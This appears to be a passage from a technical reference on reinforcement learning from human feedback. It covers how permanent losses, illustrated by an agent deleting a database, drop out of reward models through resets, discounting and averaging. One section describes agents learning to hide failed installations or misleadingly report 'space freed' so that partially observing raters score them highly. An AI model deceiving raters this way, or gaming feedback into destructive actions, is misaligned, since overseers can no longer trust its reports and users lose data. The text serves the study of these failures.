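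The contradiction depends on comparing segments of different lengths. If both segments in every pair have the same length and show only things that can happen, the true rewards of 1, 6 and 0 fit the rater's ranking, provided V(W) exceeds V(L) by more than 5. Using equal lengths is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not work in every environment. Suppose the agent could also rent out the intact database for 3 per step, while the rater still imagines that the database is only maintained after the segment ends. A T-step segment of renting that ends in deletion earns 3T + 3, and T steps of keeping the database earn T. The rater still prefers the intact database, so V(W) − V(L) has to exceed 2T + 3. This bound grows with T, so no single V works for segments of every length.

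Marklund and Van Roy offer a way to handle some violations of Axiom 2. In their example, a good state earns 1 and a bad state earns −1, and the rater counts only the rewards inside the segment. This rater would rather have earned 1 and be in the bad state than have earned nothing and still be in the good state. No imagined future within those two states justifies that preference. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add a fictitious state with zero reward and assume that the world always moves there when a segment ends. The axiom then holds in the enlarged world, and a corollary extends the theorem's conclusions to the original states.

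Adding states to the world cannot help the rater who believes in permanent loss. By the corollary, if an enlarged world satisfied both axioms, some pair (r, V) would fit the original segments. No pair does, so no enlarged world can satisfy both axioms. The extra states give the rater more futures to imagine but do not change the two conflicting comparisons.

### The price of a loss

A world can contain an irreversible action and still have only one long-run outcome. In the database with a disk that must fail one day, deletion is irreversible, but every policy ends in L. This is an exception to the claim Yu and Heidt (2026) argue for in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem. The database is instead "weakly communicating", which *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain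 MDPs* (2026) defines as having one closed set of states that can all reach one another, plus states that are transient under every policy. Yu and Heidt note that mistakes in such worlds can be undone "outside of transient behavior", but everything this database's owner cares about is transient.

Raters can therefore satisfy Axiom 2 in two quite different ways, and both put a finite price on losing the data. (These calculations, too, are original to this reference.)

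Suppose first that the rater expects an intact database to last forever and a lost one to come back with probability ρ at each step. The database always ends up in W, whichever state it starts in, so the long-run average reward is 1. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves 0 for "keep", 5 for "delete" and −1 for each step in L. Recovery takes 1/ρ steps on average, so the loss lowers the expected total by 1/ρ. This rater prefers "delete" whenever ρ is above 0.2, because 1/ρ is then less than 5.

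Now suppose that lost data never come back, but that an intact database fails anyway with probability h at each step. Every starting state eventually leads to L and the long-run average reward is 0, so the rewards stay at 1, 6 and 0. An intact database lasts 1/h steps on average, so losing it forfeits 1/h steps of ordinary reward, or 1,000 steps when h = 0.001.

With both kinds of event, the price is 1/(ρ + h).

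| Recovery per step (ρ) | Background failure per step (h) | Learned reward for "keep" | Price of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | contradictory | no finite price |

The top row uses the failure and repair rates of the backed-up database described at the beginning. A rater with those beliefs chooses "delete" about 56% of the time, because the bonus of 5 slightly exceeds the loss of 4.8.

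In the two middle rows, one rater thinks the loss is repairable and the other thinks it is permanent. Their rewards differ by a constant per step and their values differ by a constant. Both constants cancel when clips have equal length, so the two raters make identical choices. Equal-length clips therefore avoid the contradiction, but a designer cannot use them to tell whether a rater believes a loss is permanent. To find out, the designer would have to ask directly or use clips of different lengths.

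The right penalty for destroying the robot also depends on which policy the rater imagines. A rater who imagines Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot always taking the direct route would set the penalty at the robot's expected lifetime total, about 8,900 points. If the rater instead imagines it always taking the safe route, they expect it to earn 80 points per trip forever, so no finite penalty would match the loss.

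If the algorithm separates rewards from values correctly, these estimates of the loss stay in V and do no harm, because the agent computes its own. A rater who wrongly expects background failures at a rate of h = 0.01 would estimate the loss at 100, while an agent using the correct rate of 0.001 would estimate it at 1,000. But if the algorithm treats value as reward by mistake, the rater's estimate becomes part of the agent's goal.

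### Possible repairs

Without the requirement of a single long-run distribution, Axiom 1 still determines how a rater should rank segments. For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a segment together with its imagined future is approximately

g(s_T)/(1 − γ) + Σ (r(s_t, a_t) − g(s_T)) + b(s_T).

g(s_T) is the long-run average reward starting from the segment's last state, and b(s_T) is the total amount by which future rewards exceed or fall short of that average. The first term cancels between segments when g is the same in every state, leaving the bootstrapped return, but when g varies, that term depends on where the segment ends.

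One way to remove the contradiction is to give each recurrent class its own offset and keep a single score. A kept step then counts 0 in a segment that ends in W and 1 in a segment that ends in L. But if b is zero in both states, "keep" now scores 0 and "delete" scores 6, so the model predicts the wrong choice. To fix this, the designer has to add an exchange rate between the two classes.

The classical equations for multichain problems do not supply that rate. In the form that Yu and Heidt give, they are

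g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + b(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) b(s′)],

where the maximum in the lower equation covers only the actions that attain the maximum in the upper one. For the database, g is 1 in W and 0 in L. "Keep" preserves an average of 1 and "delete" leads to 0, so the upper equation eliminates "delete" before its bonus is counted. The lower equation then reduces to 1 + b(W) = 1 + b(W) in W and to b(L) = b(L) in L. Any values of b(W) and b(L) satisfy these, so nothing fixes the difference between them.

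A more faithful repair is to compare g first and use the remaining terms only to break ties, as Axiom 1 implies. Yu and Heidt's algorithm illustrates this kind of planning. It divides the world into regions within which the agent can move freely, learns the best average reward in each, and decides for each region whether to stay or leave. For the database, it compares staying in W at an average of 1 with leaving for L at an average of 0. Yu and Heidt prove that the method converges to the best averages and, after finite time, produces policies that achieve them.

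The algorithm requires a transition graph, which records the states each action can lead to. Yu and Heidt expect that agents could learn the graph by exploring, but exploring is a poor way to find out whether "delete" is permanent. The agent may also need data from several separate runs, since one run may never visit all the relevant regions. A policy with the best long-run average can also do badly for a long time first. Their basic algorithm has this weakness, and they developed two other versions partly to reduce it.

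To learn from people, the designer would need the transition graph that the rater has in mind, which may differ from the real one. The logistic formula also needs one number per segment, which a two-level ranking does not provide. The ranking would predict that raters never make a mistake when the long-run averages differ, even slightly.

Ranking policies by average reward first also makes the agent extremely cautious. A one-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss lowers the average by a billionth, which outweighs any one-off benefit, even a reward of a million. But if the database has a background failure rate h, however small, every policy averages 0, and the one-off reward needed to outweigh a permanent loss drops from infinite to 1/h.

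A hard constraint can represent the loss separately from the reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes constrained planning among the uses of a learned reward. The agent may choose only policies whose expected cost over a run of H steps, under a separate cost function c, is at most k. In the database example, the best unconstrained plan for any finite H is to keep the database until the last step and then delete it, which earns H + 5 instead of H. Assigning "delete" a cost of 1 and setting k = 0 prevents this. With k = 0.001, the agent can still gain by deleting with a probability of 0.1%.

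Someone has to write that cost function, and it covers only the losses they list. It also has to separate losses the agent causes from those that would happen anyway. If the cost applies to any loss and the background failure rate is 0.001 per step, the chance of losing the database within 100 steps is about 9.5% even with perfect care, so no policy can satisfy a limit of 0.1%.

Lazzati and Metelli's main proposal is another option when feedback leaves the penalty for a loss uncertain. They keep every reward function that fits the feedback and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy. Suppose the feedback shows only that the penalty for losing the database is between 3 and 1,000, while deleting it brings a bonus of 5. Always keeping the database falls short by at most 2, while always deleting it could fall short by 995. The rule therefore recommends keeping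 it almost always, but deleting it with a probability of about 0.2%, which makes the expected shortfall the same whether the penalty is 3 or 1,000. Their algorithm only estimates how strongly a person prefers one given policy to another, so it does not do this planning.

### The case for finite prices

People may want a permanent loss to count as only finitely bad. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) considers an agent that can succeed, idle or crash, and a lottery between success and a crash. If someone prefers success to idling and idling to a crash, and would accept at most a 1% risk of a crash in the lottery rather than idle, then they rate a crash 99 times as far below idling as success is above it. Only a person who refuses every such gamble, however small the risk, treats a crash as infinitely bad, and that person could approve of almost no useful action by a machine with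 access to live data.

Physical systems also have nonzero background failure rates. If a step lasts one minute and a disk lasts ten years on average, losing its contents means losing about 5.3 million steps of ordinary reward. A rater who believes this satisfies Axiom 2 and would practically always choose "keep". On this view, a rater who imagines that the database lasts forever is mistaken.

This is a good reason not to require infinite penalties, but the source of the finite ones is less reassuring. The penalty in V depends on how much the rater cares about the data, how long the rater expects them to survive, and how easily the rater thinks someone could restore them. A rater who expects the database to last only four more steps on average will approve of deleting it. That is sensible if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the algorithm has to separate the rater's forecast from the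 rater's goal, which is harder when penalties are very large.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model to raters who are unsure how the world works. Such a rater might think failure rates of 0.01 and 0.001 are equally likely. The average loss is then 550, about three times the loss of 182 at the average failure rate. If the rater thinks there is even a small chance that the database never fails and can never be restored, the average loss is infinite again and the original problem returns.

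### Later work on the assumption

As of December 2026, no published work appears to extend the Alignment Theorem to raters who imagine several long-run outcomes. The 2025 paper by Marklund and colleagues on confusing means with ends keeps the bootstrapped return and subtracts a single average reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) leaves the bootstrapped return to future work. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an ergodic, unichain world as the standard assumption for average-reward objectives.

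Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attach rewards to whole outcomes, so they don't need to assume that effects wash out. An outcome can be the entire history of a database, which lets the model express a permanent loss. But rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the penalty for any loss is finite. They define "catastrophe" as performance below a safety threshold, which need not be irreversible. They prove that when the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, the information needed to specify a safe goal grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. They expect p to be tiny for complex systems, so stating preferences outcome by outcome would be impractical.

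In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) replace the reward function with a measure of how strongly a person prefers one state and action to another, which allows preferences to be cyclic. A policy is optimal if the person doesn't prefer any other policy's long-run behavior. They prove that an optimal policy exists and can be computed efficiently, but only for unichain worlds.

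The database example shows why the method needs the unichain condition. The method searches over all long-run shares of time that satisfy balance equations, which require the flow into each state to equal the flow out. In a unichain world, each solution has a policy that achieves it from any starting state. For the database, "all the time in W" satisfies the equations even if the agent starts in L. The method could therefore select a plan that depends on data the agent has already lost.

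## Checking for resets, discounting and averaging elsewhere in training

A designer can repair the feedback model and still train an agent that disregards permanent losses. The requirement of a single long-run distribution concerns the future that raters imagine. Lasting effects can also drop out later, in the training objective, even when every rater has judged them correctly. This happens when episodes restart, when prompts arrive independently, when discounting shrinks the future, and when harm counts only on average. (The calculations about the database and the delivery robot in this section are original to this reference.)

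### Episodes that restart

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns over K episodes of H steps each. In every episode, the agent runs its current policy once, a fixed reference policy separately runs once, and M sources, such as annotators or reward models, each pick the better run. Performance is the probability L that an ideal rater prefers the agent's run to the reference run. Regret is the total shortfall from the best achievable L over all K episodes. The main regret bound grows in proportion to √(K/M) + ω, where ω caps the total deviation of any source's choice probabilities from the ideal rater's.

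The problem statement starts every episode k from the same state, s_{k,1} = s_1. Because L is a probability, no episode can add more than 1 to the regret. An agent that deletes the database in episode 3 therefore adds at most 1 to the regret for that episode, and the data are restored at the start of episode 4. With one perfect source, 10,000 episodes and a constant of 1, the regret bound allows a hundred completely failed episodes.

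Suppose each episode of the database example lasts 20 steps. The best plan is to delete the database on the last step, as in any finite run, which earns 25 instead of the 20 from constant upkeep. Over 100 episodes, constant upkeep earns 2,000. The deletion plan earns 2,500 if the database is restored at each restart, but only 25 in total if nobody restores it.

Restarts are useful because they let a learner try each option many times from the same starting point and compare the results fairly. Shi and colleagues also let the reward depend on the whole history of an episode, so raters can mark down a run that ends with the data gone. A large enough penalty would stop the agent from deleting the data on the last step, but a deletion made while exploring would still count as a loss of at most one episode.

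The assumption that effects wash out is true for an agent that gets a fresh container for every task and can write nowhere else. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from faults while training language-model agents, is built for such containers. It saves the files and running processes together with the model's text, so that a run can resume from a consistent point. Its guarantee does not cover remote services that the agent can write to.

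Restarts on real devices are often incomplete. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so between episodes the phone is only returned to its home screen. Changes to files or the clipboard may carry over, and no local reset can withdraw a social media post. The paper treats these leftovers as useful preparation for real use, but still runs full resets periodically so that tasks don't become trivial. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested agents on simulated robot tasks without any resets, and they got permanently stuck as more of the environment was made irreversible.

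In a paper, resets appear as a fixed starting state, or a fixed distribution of starting states, next to a sum over episodes. In code, they usually appear as a reset function.

### Prompts that arrive independently

Language-model training often shortens the episode to a single response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes the common assumption that each prompt x is an independent draw from a fixed distribution d₀. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the original model, the objective is to maximise

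E[r(x, a)], with x drawn from d₀ and the response a drawn from π(·|x).

The policy π does not affect the prompt distribution d₀. Whatever the model writes, the next prompt is drawn from d₀, and the files needed to answer it are still there.

Suppose half the prompts ask an agent to free disk space and half ask for a report from the database. On a disk-space prompt, deleting the database earns 6 and leaving it alone earns 1. A successful report also earns 1. If the database still exists for every report prompt in the training data, an agent that deletes it averages 3.5 per prompt, and one that leaves it alone averages 1. In deployment, the first deletion makes every later report impossible and leaves nothing more to delete, so the deleting agent's average falls towards zero while the other agent still averages 1.

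*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into its context, which a developer can always roll back by cutting text, and the outside world, which a developer can restore only in part. Opening a new conversation clears the context but doesn't undo changes to the disk. Long-term memory further weakens the assumption that a new conversation is a full reset, because notes saved in one session become part of the prompt in the next.

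Treating prompts as independent lets developers train on them in any order and makes the statistics much simpler. This does little harm when a model only answers questions. It does no harm even for agents if the scores are accurate advantages, as in Knox and colleagues' interpretation.

A quick way to find the assumption in a training pipeline is to check whether shuffling the prompts would change anything. If it wouldn't, but the order of the same requests would matter on a live machine, the objective leaves out the effect of earlier requests on later ones.

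### A ceiling on any loss

When rewards lie between 0 and r_max, discounting limits the value of every state to

r_max + γ·r_max + γ²·r_max + … = r_max/(1 − γ).

Discounting limits how much any loss can reduce an agent's return. At γ = 0.99, an intact database that earns 1 per step has a discounted value of 100, so any one-off reward above 100 justifies deleting it. This limit is the same whether the data would have lasted a week or a century.

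Discounting reduces the penalty further when the harm is delayed, as when an agent leaks a password now and an intruder uses it to destroy the database 500 steps later.

| Discount factor | Cost of losing the database now | The same cost in time, at one step per minute | Cost of a loss 500 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 minutes | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.66 |
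| 0.999 | 1,000 | About 17 hours | 606 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | About 7 days | 9,512 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent would leak the password to gain a single step's ordinary reward.

Discounting also shrinks the difference between a long interruption and a permanent one. If an outage loses 1 unit of reward per step, an outage of T steps reduces the discounted return by (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, losing the database for 458 steps reduces the return by 99, and losing it forever reduces it by 100. An agent choosing between the two would accept the permanent loss for any extra discounted reward above 1.

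The usual defence of discounting is that it keeps infinite sums finite and makes algorithms converge. A more substantive defence is that it can account for a real chance of failure. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a loss the same value as a 1% chance, at every step, that the database fails anyway. If that is the real failure rate, 100 is the right value for the loss. But a designer who picks 0.99 because training is stable at that setting trains the agent as if disks failed at that rate, which nobody believes. Marklund and Van Roy avoid the ceiling on the loss by letting γ approach 1. Baumann and colleagues study the gap between averages over many runs and averages over time, and leave open how discounting relates to it.

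A system's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) multiplied by the length of a step. If this is much shorter than the expected life of something the agent could destroy, the objective undervalues that thing.

### Averages over many runs

Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot shows how an average can favour an action that eventually ends everything. On the direct route it expects about 89 points a trip, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, and the safe route pays 80. Since a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the expected total for n trips on the direct route is

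89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(n−1)) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n),

compared with 80n on the safe one. The direct route is still ahead after 22 trips, by 1,767 points to 1,760. After 23 trips the safe route leads, by 1,840 to 1,839.

Comparing the robots by number of trips makes the safe route look better than it is, because each of its trips takes twice as long. If both robots run for the same amount of time, the safe one needs about 1,900 time steps to catch up.

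| Time steps | Direct route: expected total | Safe route: total | Chance that the direct robot still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,622 | 800 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 5,649 | 4,000 | 37% |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 7,600 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 8,851 | 20,000 | 0.7% |

Raters who add up the rewards in shorter segments will therefore favour the direct route on average. Individual clips can mislead them even at longer lengths, because each clip shows only one of the possible outcomes. If both clips show the same number of trips, up to 76, the robot taking the direct route has the higher total more than half the time.

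The harm depends on how the algorithm uses the choices. If it infers the rewards, 100 per delivery and −1 per step, it can combine them with the 1% risk and plan for a long run, and it will then take the safe route. An algorithm that trains the policy directly to produce clips that win comparisons will take the direct route.

An average over many runs can hide what happens in a typical run, even when every loss can be recovered. This problem is easy to confuse with reachability, where a destroyed robot, for example, cannot return to service. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained a standard algorithm to choose what share of its wealth to stake on a coin toss, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. A run of heads can always win the money back. Starting from 100, the median run had 0.00025 left after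 1,000 rounds, although the mean was 115. When they trained the algorithm on changes in the logarithm of wealth instead, the median rose to 5,645. Staking everything maximizes expected wealth, while staking 25% maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

Rescaling the rewards in this way corrects the average, but a destroyed robot still can't recover. Baumann and colleagues note that optimising the average reward per step would not solve the coin game, since the method still takes an expectation over the tosses.

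Averaging over starting points can also go wrong. In another of their examples, the same robot may start work in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. The policy that does best on average may be wrong for both places.

An expectation is still a sensible objective for someone who runs many robots and can replace each one, and it is much easier to estimate than a rare extreme. Its suitability depends on whether the person who bears the loss owns the whole fleet or only one machine.

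### Expected cost and tail risk

Safety training for language models often relies on an average of this kind. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model C on the second. A positive cost marks a harmful response. They began with a strict rule, C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model might give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replaced it with

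E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

where the constant d makes the limit tighter or looser. During training, an adjustable penalty weight rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is within the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for relaxing the rule.

Under the relaxed rule, harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' evaluation set fell from 53% to 2.45% after three rounds of training. But averaging allows good behaviour on one prompt to offset bad behaviour on another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, so the model passes with an average of −2.5 even though the second response is unsafe. An agent could likewise complete 999 harmless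 sessions at a cost of −1 each, wipe a customer's only database at a cost of 500, and pass with an average of about −0.5.

Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as zero, so a response gets no credit for being safer than necessary. The two responses in their example then average 2.5, which puts the model over the limit. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training on the ordinary average did not make it safer, but training on their version reduced the number of unsafe responses.

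*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on expected cost and adds a statistical guarantee that the model meets it. The guarantee protects against an unlucky sample of test prompts, but low costs on some prompts can still offset high costs on others.

Other work looks at the worst outcomes directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average result among the worst fraction α of cases. For one trip on the robot's direct route, the worst 1% of trips earn 0, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0, compared with 80 on the safe route. At α = 0.1, the worst cases also include many successful trips, and the direct route's CVaR rises to 81. CVaR is higher for the safe route only when α is below 0.09, so a designer who chooses a seemingly cautious 10% would make the same decision as one who uses the plain average.

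Learning is harder when α is smaller. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study preference learning when an adversary can flip up to C of the raters' answers over K episodes. With known transition probabilities, the two main terms of their regret bound grow in proportion to √(K/α) and C/α. Going from the ordinary average (α = 1) to the average of the worst 1% of outcomes (α = 0.01) makes the first term 10 times larger and the second 100 times larger. Their measure covers complete trajectories, so it can include later consequences within an episode, but every episode begins from the same known state.

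Versions for language models usually apply the tail measure to single responses. The risk-averse objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) averages over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation instead of its average size.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. If Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses stay at or below, they require

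∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where "ref" is the model before safety training and the integral runs from 0 to 1. They set κ to 10. Taken literally, this counts only the places where the new model is cheaper. A model that saves 11 points over 99% of the distribution reaches 10.89 and passes, however bad its worst 1% becomes. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee accordingly requires that the new model be nowhere worse, which they report is typically almost true by the end of training. They also offer versions that put more weight on the costly end.

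The gains over the ordinary average were modest. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 97% of the CVaR version's responses were safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that neither method used in training, a separate model rated the CVaR version less harmful in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, and the rest were ties. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

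None of these measures adds up risk over an agent's lifetime unless the designer applies it to whole lifetimes. If an agent wipes a database in one task out of 10,000, about 99% of even its worst 1% of tasks don't involve a wipe. At 1,000 tasks a day, the same agent has a 63% chance of wiping at least one database within ten days.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Similar assumptions appear when people demonstrate behaviour instead of comparing it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who usually picks good actions but takes every available action some of the time. They show that the demonstrator's policy π alone cannot separate reward from value. For any value function v one cares to choose, the reward

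r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ p(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

explains the behaviour perfectly, where λ measures how random the demonstrator is.

Demonstrations of a fixed, known length can resolve this if the rewards do not change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. For deterministic worlds, Cao and colleagues give several conditions under which the rewards are then identifiable up to a constant. One condition is that the chain produced by random actions is irreducible and aperiodic, meaning that every state can lead to every other and the chain has no fixed cycle. The database does not meet this condition, because L never leads back to W. It does meet an alternative condition, which requires only that the starting state can lead back to itself and that every state is reachable from it. "Keep" leads from the starting state back to itself, and "delete" leads to L.

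Two steps are enough in this case. The example uses λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, with a single action available in L and nothing to gain after the end. The demonstrator deletes the database 99.3% of the time on the last step, since nothing comes afterwards, but 28% of the time with two steps left. The difference shows how much the demonstrator cares about having the database for one more step.

An observer needs many demonstrations, each starting with an intact database, to see those percentages. A single endless demonstration would contain at most one deletion, after which the observer would never see W again. For learning from a single demonstration, Cao and colleagues require that every state can lead to every other, so that each choice recurs indefinitely. Their theory therefore allows irreversible actions only if someone can keep resetting the environment.

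### A short checklist

1. List what each reset restores, including files, accounts, messages and the agent's own notes. Mark everything that nobody will restore in deployment.
2. Take a sequence of real requests and change the order. If the outcomes would differ, train and test on connected sequences as well as separate prompts.
3. Convert 1/(1 − γ) into hours or days. Compare it with the life of the most valuable thing the agent could destroy, and with the delay before the damage would show.
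4. Next to every expectation, write what it averages over. Then calculate the chance of at least one permanent loss over all the tasks a single deployed agent will perform.
5. If the rewards come from demonstrations, count how many of them begin before the irreversible choice.

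## How people judge lasting side effects

So far the raters in the database example have been imaginary, with beliefs and preferences set by a few numbers. A real rater who mistakenly approves of "delete" may not have seen that the data disappeared, may have seen it but expected somebody to restore it, or may have known that the loss was permanent and cared too little about it. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, but showing the rater more of the screen helps only with the first mistake, and telling them about backups helps only with the second.

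As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how the raters who train language models judge whether an effect is permanent. The closest evidence comes from a simulated delivery van, driving videos, surveys about household robots, and users of AI agents.

### Damage out of view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. The rater reads something like a log file, forms a belief about the events behind it, and scores the segment by its expected total reward under that belief. The training algorithm assumes the rater saw everything. In one example, an agent installing software can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If the log contains no message, the agent may have hidden a failed installation or may never have tried. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to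 one with an error in it, so the agent learns to hide errors.

A small change to the database example shows the same effect. In this version, a user asks the agent to free some disk space. Deleting temporary files is worth 6 and deleting the database is worth −94, but the screen shows "space freed" either way. A rater who believes that 99% of these messages come from deleting temporary files gives the message an expected value of 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−94) = 5. If the agent reports that it could not free any space, the rater gives the report a score of 0.

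On a machine with no temporary files, the agent can only report failure or delete the database. The rater prefers "space freed" with a probability of 99.3%, so training favours deletion. To prefer the honest report, the rater would have to suspect a deletion behind more than 6% of "space freed" messages. The rater's 99% estimate may have been accurate before training began, but it becomes wrong as the agent learns to delete, and the rater can't see this from the screen.

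Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, any policy that training favours over the truly best one because it only looks best must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it sacrifices actual performance to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. With a suspicious rater, an agent might similarly spend hours displaying backup checks that nobody needs.

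Giving the algorithm the rater's beliefs does not always solve the problem. In the disk-space example, the rater's choices reveal only the weighted average of 5, which many pairs of numbers can produce.

| Worth of deleting temporary files | Worth of deleting the database | Expected worth of "space freed" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −94 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 104 | 5 |

All three rows predict the same choices, even though deleting the database is the agent's best action in the last one. Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited data cannot distinguish two reward functions if the average difference between their totals, under the rater's beliefs, is the same for every possible observation. Here, a clip that shows the deletion would reveal which row is correct, because the rater would then score the deletion separately.

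In four small test cases with simulated raters, the standard algorithm never found the best policy. An algorithm that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the rater's choices would not be enough to determine the best policy.

The same model covers damage that happens after a segment ends, if the later steps count as part of the sequence and the rater sees none of them. For example, an agent may save a password in a public folder or a private one, and both clips may end on the same screen. The rater's choice then depends entirely on a guess about where the agent saved it. The theory assumes that raters assign a probability to every possible hidden event. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and their study had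 no human participants.

There is some evidence that agents do things their users don't expect. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. When asked to plan a two-day schedule, the agent also saved a file to the student's folder, and eight students wrote that this surprised them. An extra file is easy to delete, but an agent could also make a permanent change that its user didn't expect.

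### Whether people look past the end of a segment

A rater who sees everything in a clip still has to think about what comes next. Knox and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge a delivery van's movements on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the run. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

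After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these choices somewhat better than the partial return did. Its score is roughly equivalent to giving each recorded choice a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return and 50% for a coin toss. Neither model predicts people well, but participants could also call two segments equal, which limits how well any such model can do.

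Another of their results is more relevant to lasting effects. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end. In the two groups of pairs large enough to test, the rank correlation was at least 0.3, too strong to attribute to chance. So, at least in a simple task, people consider where a segment leads, which the partial return leaves out.

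The regret model also needed less data. With small training batches of about 18 to 90 choices, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did. With larger batches, both models always succeeded.

Participants knew the rules, could see the sheep on the map and had practised, so conditions favoured foresight. The researchers also discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, taking this as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. This is reasonable for comparing two models of attentive raters, but it means the experiment cannot show how often people misjudge the one outcome in this task that resembles a catastrophe.

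### Beliefs about the agent

What people expect after a segment also depends on how competent they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other drove more cautiously, leaving more room for error.

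Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta compares every person in one group with every person in the other. If there were no ties, the person from the crash group would have given the more cautious answers in about 66% of these pairs.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show which video changed people's minds. The researchers collected data from 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, after applying attention checks and balancing group sizes. They also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent can shift preferences, but a weak basis for estimating the size of that shift in ordinary training.

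When an action risks permanent harm, a small change in how likely a rater thinks that harm is can change whether they approve. Suppose a shortcut through the database's folder saves work worth 2 points, but the agent might slip and delete the data, losing 100. The shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of a slip is below 2%. A rater who has just watched a polished demonstration might put the chance at 0.1% and approve. One who has seen the agent fumble might put it at 5% and object. Both understand that deletion is permanent, and they care equally about the data. If the agent could easily undo a slip and lose only 1 point, both would approve.

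Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge actions by what the agent will realistically be able to do after training. In a simulation, they put an agent on a grid with a goal that gave a reward of 200 and two cliffs that each gave a penalty of 200, and made it act at random some of the time.

| The agent's random actions | Raters' assumption | Average return after training |
|---|---|---|
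| None | None | 7.9 |
| None | 50% | 3.5 |
| 10% | None | 3.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 10% | −10.9 |
| 50% | 50% | −7.4 |

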